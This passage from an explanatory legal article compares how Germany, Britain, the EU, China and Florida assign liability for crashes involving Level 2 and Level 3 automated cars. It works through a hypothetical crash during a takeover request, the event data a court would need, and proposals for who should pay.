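Section 1a allows the use of "highly or fully automated" driving functions, which include Level 3, for their intended purpose. The system must be able to detect when the driver needs to take over and alert her with sufficient time to do so, but the Act does not specify how many seconds that is. Whoever switches the system on legally remains the driver, even while the car is steering.

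Under section 1b, a Level 3 driver may turn her attention away from the traffic and the controls, but must stay alert enough to take over. She must do so without undue delay when the system issues a takeover request, or when she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. A driver who ignores a burst tyre is therefore at fault even without a takeover request, but one who misses a small mark on the road while reading probably isn't.

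The injured person can receive compensation without settling any of this. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries the vehicle causes in operation, even if no one was at fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurance pays. The driver is also liable unless she can show she was not at fault. For crashes caused by the use of an automated function, the Act raises the limit on the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries from €5 million to €10 million.

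The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker. The driver has weaker protection for her own injuries, because the keeper's strict liability does not cover somebody who was operating the vehicle. A Level 3 driver hurt by her own car may therefore have to prove a defect herself.

### Britain's user-in-charge

The Automated Vehicles Act uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who is in a position to control an authorised car but is not doing so because its self-driving feature is on. During that time, she cannot commit an offence through the way the car drives. Responsibility for its driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that a regulator can fine or strip of its authorisation. The user-in-charge remains responsible for things such as insurance and whether passengers wear seat belts.

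The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand". It must give the driver a set period that is long enough to prepare to take control and then take it. The driver's protection from prosecution ends when she takes control or when the period runs out, whichever comes first. A driver who sleeps through the period can therefore be prosecuted for what the car does next, although the car must also be able to cope safely with a driver who does not respond.

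Compensation depends on an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured people and can then claim against whoever was responsible. Unlike the German keeper's liability, this covers the person in the driver's seat. But she can lose her claim if the accident was entirely due to her negligently letting the car drive itself when that was not appropriate.

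The 2024 Act also addresses perceived safety by making it an offence to use restricted terms to market vehicles that lack authorisation, or to issue communications likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. A British prosecutor would not need to show that the confusion caused a crash.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under the new directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. Because the test is what people are entitled to expect, a court need not accept whatever drivers actually believe. Widespread overconfidence therefore helps an injured person's claim most when the maker encouraged it.

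The 1985 directive, which still covers older products, has a similar test. The new directive expressly states that software is a product and holds makers liable for defects that arise from updates they control. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It must presume a defect if the maker refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The maker can rebut either presumption.

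A maker that is liable to a bystander must pay full compensation even if the driver was also at fault, but it can then try to recover part of the money from the driver. If Florida had this rule, Benavides's parents and Angulo could have claimed the whole $129 million from Tesla instead of a third of it. An injured driver's own fault can still reduce her compensation.

### China's court opinion and draft law

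China's Supreme People's Court set out four rules in its 2026 opinion, as a lawyer explains in the discussion reported by 郑:

- Ordinary traffic law decides who pays after a crash, whether the car has driver assistance or drives itself.
- If a defect in the car caused the crash, the injured person can claim from the maker or seller without proving carelessness.
- If a defect and a driver's mistake combined to cause the harm, each side pays according to its part in it.
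- If a maker or seller misled buyers about how automated or capable a car is, they can claim compensation.

The third rule applies to a common Level 2 crash, in which the driver lets go of the wheel and falls asleep, and a faulty system gives no alarm. Under the fourth, buyers who prove fraud can claim a refund plus three times the price. The lawyer says that a phrase such as "advanced intelligent driving" becomes evidence in court.

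At Level 2, the driver alone receives any fines and penalty points. According to a former prosecutor in the same discussion, this applies even if the system drove through a red light.

China's draft traffic law has a chapter on automated vehicles that would define them, set conditions for their use and assign responsibility for violations. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reports that Beijing appears inclined to make the carmaker liable while a Level 3 system is active. The legislature can still change the draft.

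### A driver asleep in the passenger seat

Criminal courts can punish a driver for creating a risk, even if nobody is hurt. In a Chinese case that 郑 describes, a man named Wang drove away from his housing estate at about 1:15 am on 13 September 2025 after drinking. He turned on the car's Level 2 system, used an illegal accessory to get around its driver monitoring, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped on a road near his destination at 1:37 am, and passers-by called the police because it was in the way.

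The court convicted Wang of dangerous driving, sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan. It reasoned that a Level 2 system only assists, so the person who switches it on is still the driver, wherever he sits. The Supreme People's Court has since published the ruling as Guiding Case 271, which other courts use as a reference.

The case was easy in one respect, because the driver had installed a device to defeat the monitoring and could hardly claim he did not know that he had to supervise the car. The ruling also offers little guidance on Level 3, where the driver is allowed to hand over the driving to the car.

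### One crash under each set of rules

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 60 km/h on a motorway when it issues a takeover request, giving the driver ten seconds to respond. The driver has been reading. She takes the wheel after eight seconds, which switches the system off. One second later, the car hits a roadworks barrier and injures a worker standing behind it.

If the car held its speed, the barrier was 150 metres away when the request began. Braking at 4 m/s² from 60 km/h takes about 35 metres, so the car could have started braking almost seven seconds later and still stopped in time. When the driver took over, about 17 metres remained. Immediate full braking at 8 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to roughly 12 km/h. If she needed half a second to press the pedal, she would have hit the barrier at about 43 km/h.

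The maker is in the weaker position on these facts because it allowed the driver ten seconds on a road with only nine seconds of clear space, and the car did not slow down. But the result depends on what the sensors could detect and what the driver did in the final second.

In Germany, the keeper's insurer pays the worker. The driver then has to show that she was not at fault. Responding within ten seconds is not enough to show this, because the Act requires her to take over without undue delay. Eight seconds may be too long if the record shows that she heard the request but finished her page first, though it may not be if she put down her book at once and needed the time to understand the road. In a claim against the maker, the insurer could argue that the request did not leave her enough time.

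**Britain.** If the 2024 Act were fully in force, the driver could not be prosecuted for how the car drove in the first eight seconds. In the ninth second she would be an ordinary driver, and a court would compare her with a careful and competent driver who had just taken over in the same situation. The car was no longer driving itself when it hit the barrier, but the 2018 Act also covers accidents that an automated car only partly caused. The insurer would therefore probably have to pay the worker if the danger arose before the handover. The regulator could investigate the company responsible for the system.

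If the car went on sale after 9 December 2026, the worker or the keeper's insurer could claim against the maker under the new EU directive. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to handle emergencies even during a takeover request. If the data show that the car detected the barrier and broke this rule, the court must presume a defect. Any fault by the driver would not reduce the maker's liability to the worker.

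Under China's current rules, the police would first assess how far each party's conduct contributed to the crash. The worker could also claim from the maker by proving a defect, and a court could divide the damages if the driver had also been slow to react. The draft law would make carmakers liable while Level 3 is active, but this may not resolve the case because the system had switched off a second before impact. The final text would need to cover dangers that begin before a handover and cause harm just after it.

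In Florida, a jury would consider whether a reasonable Level 3 driver would have responded sooner, and whether ordinary consumers would expect a car that gives its driver ten seconds to respond to have ten seconds of clear road ahead. If the jury valued the worker's injuries at $1 million and put 80% of the fault on the maker, the worker would collect $800,000 from the maker and would have to seek the rest from the driver.

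Which law applies matters most to the injured person when nobody is to blame. If a gust of wind had instead blown the barrier into the lane at seven seconds, the system would have had no earlier chance to detect it, the car would have had no fault, and the driver would have made no mistake. The German keeper's insurer would still have to pay, unless the court treated the gust as force majeure. In China, the driver's side would owe at most 10% of the loss to a worker on foot who was not at fault. In Florida, the worker might recover nothing from either the driver or the maker.

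### The data that decide it

To decide the hypothetical case fairly, a court needs a timeline of the events leading up to the impact. A record showing only who was in control at impact would point to the driver, as it would if the system had disengaged at the last second.

| Fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| When the sensors first detected the barrier | Shows whether the request came late |
| When the request began and how it escalated | Starts the driver's duty to take over |
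| The car's speed and braking during the request | Shows whether the car dealt with the danger while it was still driving |
| What the driver was doing and where she was looking | Shows whether she delayed or was still getting ready |
| The exact moment and cause of the switch-off | Separates a deliberate takeover from a system failure or an accidental nudge |
| Steering and braking in the final second | Shows whether she made the crash better or worse |

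German law requires Level 3 cars to store the time and position of each change of control, takeover request and technical fault. The keeper must make the data available to people who need them to pursue a claim. These data would establish the ten, eight and nine seconds. The claim against the maker, however, depends on when the car first detected the barrier, which the data would not show and perhaps only the maker knows.

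Disclosure rules therefore matter as much as the definition of a defect. The EU directive helps because it puts makers that withhold evidence at a disadvantage. In China, a legal specialist at the carmaker Geely advises drivers to save their dashcam footage and tell the maker at once that driver assistance was involved, so that it preserves its logs, according to 郑. If the maker refuses to provide the logs, the driver can ask the authorities or a court to order their release. A driver with a head injury can't be expected to follow this advice, so automatic preservation of the logs would be fairer.

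### Who should pay

The case for making the maker liable is strongest at Level 3. The maker decides when the system can be used, how early it requests a takeover and what the car does in the meantime. It also has records from the whole fleet. If the maker pays for crashes during handovers, it has a reason to make handovers safer, and it can spread the cost across the price of every car.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that large awards act as an "innovation tax" that could keep life-saving technology off the market. This objection has some force if a system prevents more crashes than it causes, because the maker pays for the crashes that remain but receives nothing for those it prevents. It is weaker for Level 2 systems, which have not been shown to prevent crashes. It also concerns the size of awards more than who should pay them. Another objection is that drivers might become careless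 if the maker always paid. Most drivers already have a strong reason to avoid a crash, but a rule that held Tesla wholly liable for McGee's conduct would be hard to defend.

Dividing damages by fault gives both the driver and the maker some reason to prevent crashes. It suits Level 2, where a distracted driver and a weak safeguard often contribute to the same crash. But the percentages are rough, since no measurement could show that McGee was 67% responsible rather than 50% or 80%. People also tend to blame drivers even when they could hardly have avoided the crash. Dividing fault is also expensive and slow. Benavides died in 2019, and the appeal was still under way seven years later.

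Public compensation would spare injured people a fight over liability. Keiichi Ito proposes it in a 2026 paper, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026). He starts from "permitted risk", a German legal doctrine under which society tolerates the dangers of driving for its benefits. Ito argues that society has enjoyed those benefits while leaving individual drivers with almost all the liability when accidents happen, which he considers untenable once automation removes the driver's judgement from the chain of causes. He would treat such accidents as legally justified and move liability to the public authorities that approve and supervise the technology. Manufacturers would contribute to a fund modelled on compensation for nuclear damage.

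The proposal fits the crash with the windblown barrier, where everyone behaved properly but somebody still has to bear the loss. It fits Level 3 less well in general, because a takeover request makes the driver's judgement relevant again. A scheme limited to automated driving would need a rule for the seconds around a handover, and lawyers would argue over where automated driving ends instead of over fault.

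A public fund could also weaken the maker's reason to improve. If every company paid the same amount per car, one with poor handovers would pass much of the resulting cost to its competitors. Contributions would have to rise with each system's crash rate, but calculating that rate requires mileage and crash data that makers now withhold. Authorities that had to pay for crashes involving systems they approved might also reject systems that would save lives, since they would not have to pay for the crashes those systems could have prevented.

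Germany's arrangement already provides much of what a fund would. Insurance pays the injured person first, and the insurer can then pursue the maker with more money and expertise than that person has. The arrangement would work better for Level 3 if it also covered the driver's own injuries, as British law does, and if insurers received the sensor data automatically. But insurers will not pursue every small claim, so makers may escape the cost of minor crashes even when their systems caused them.
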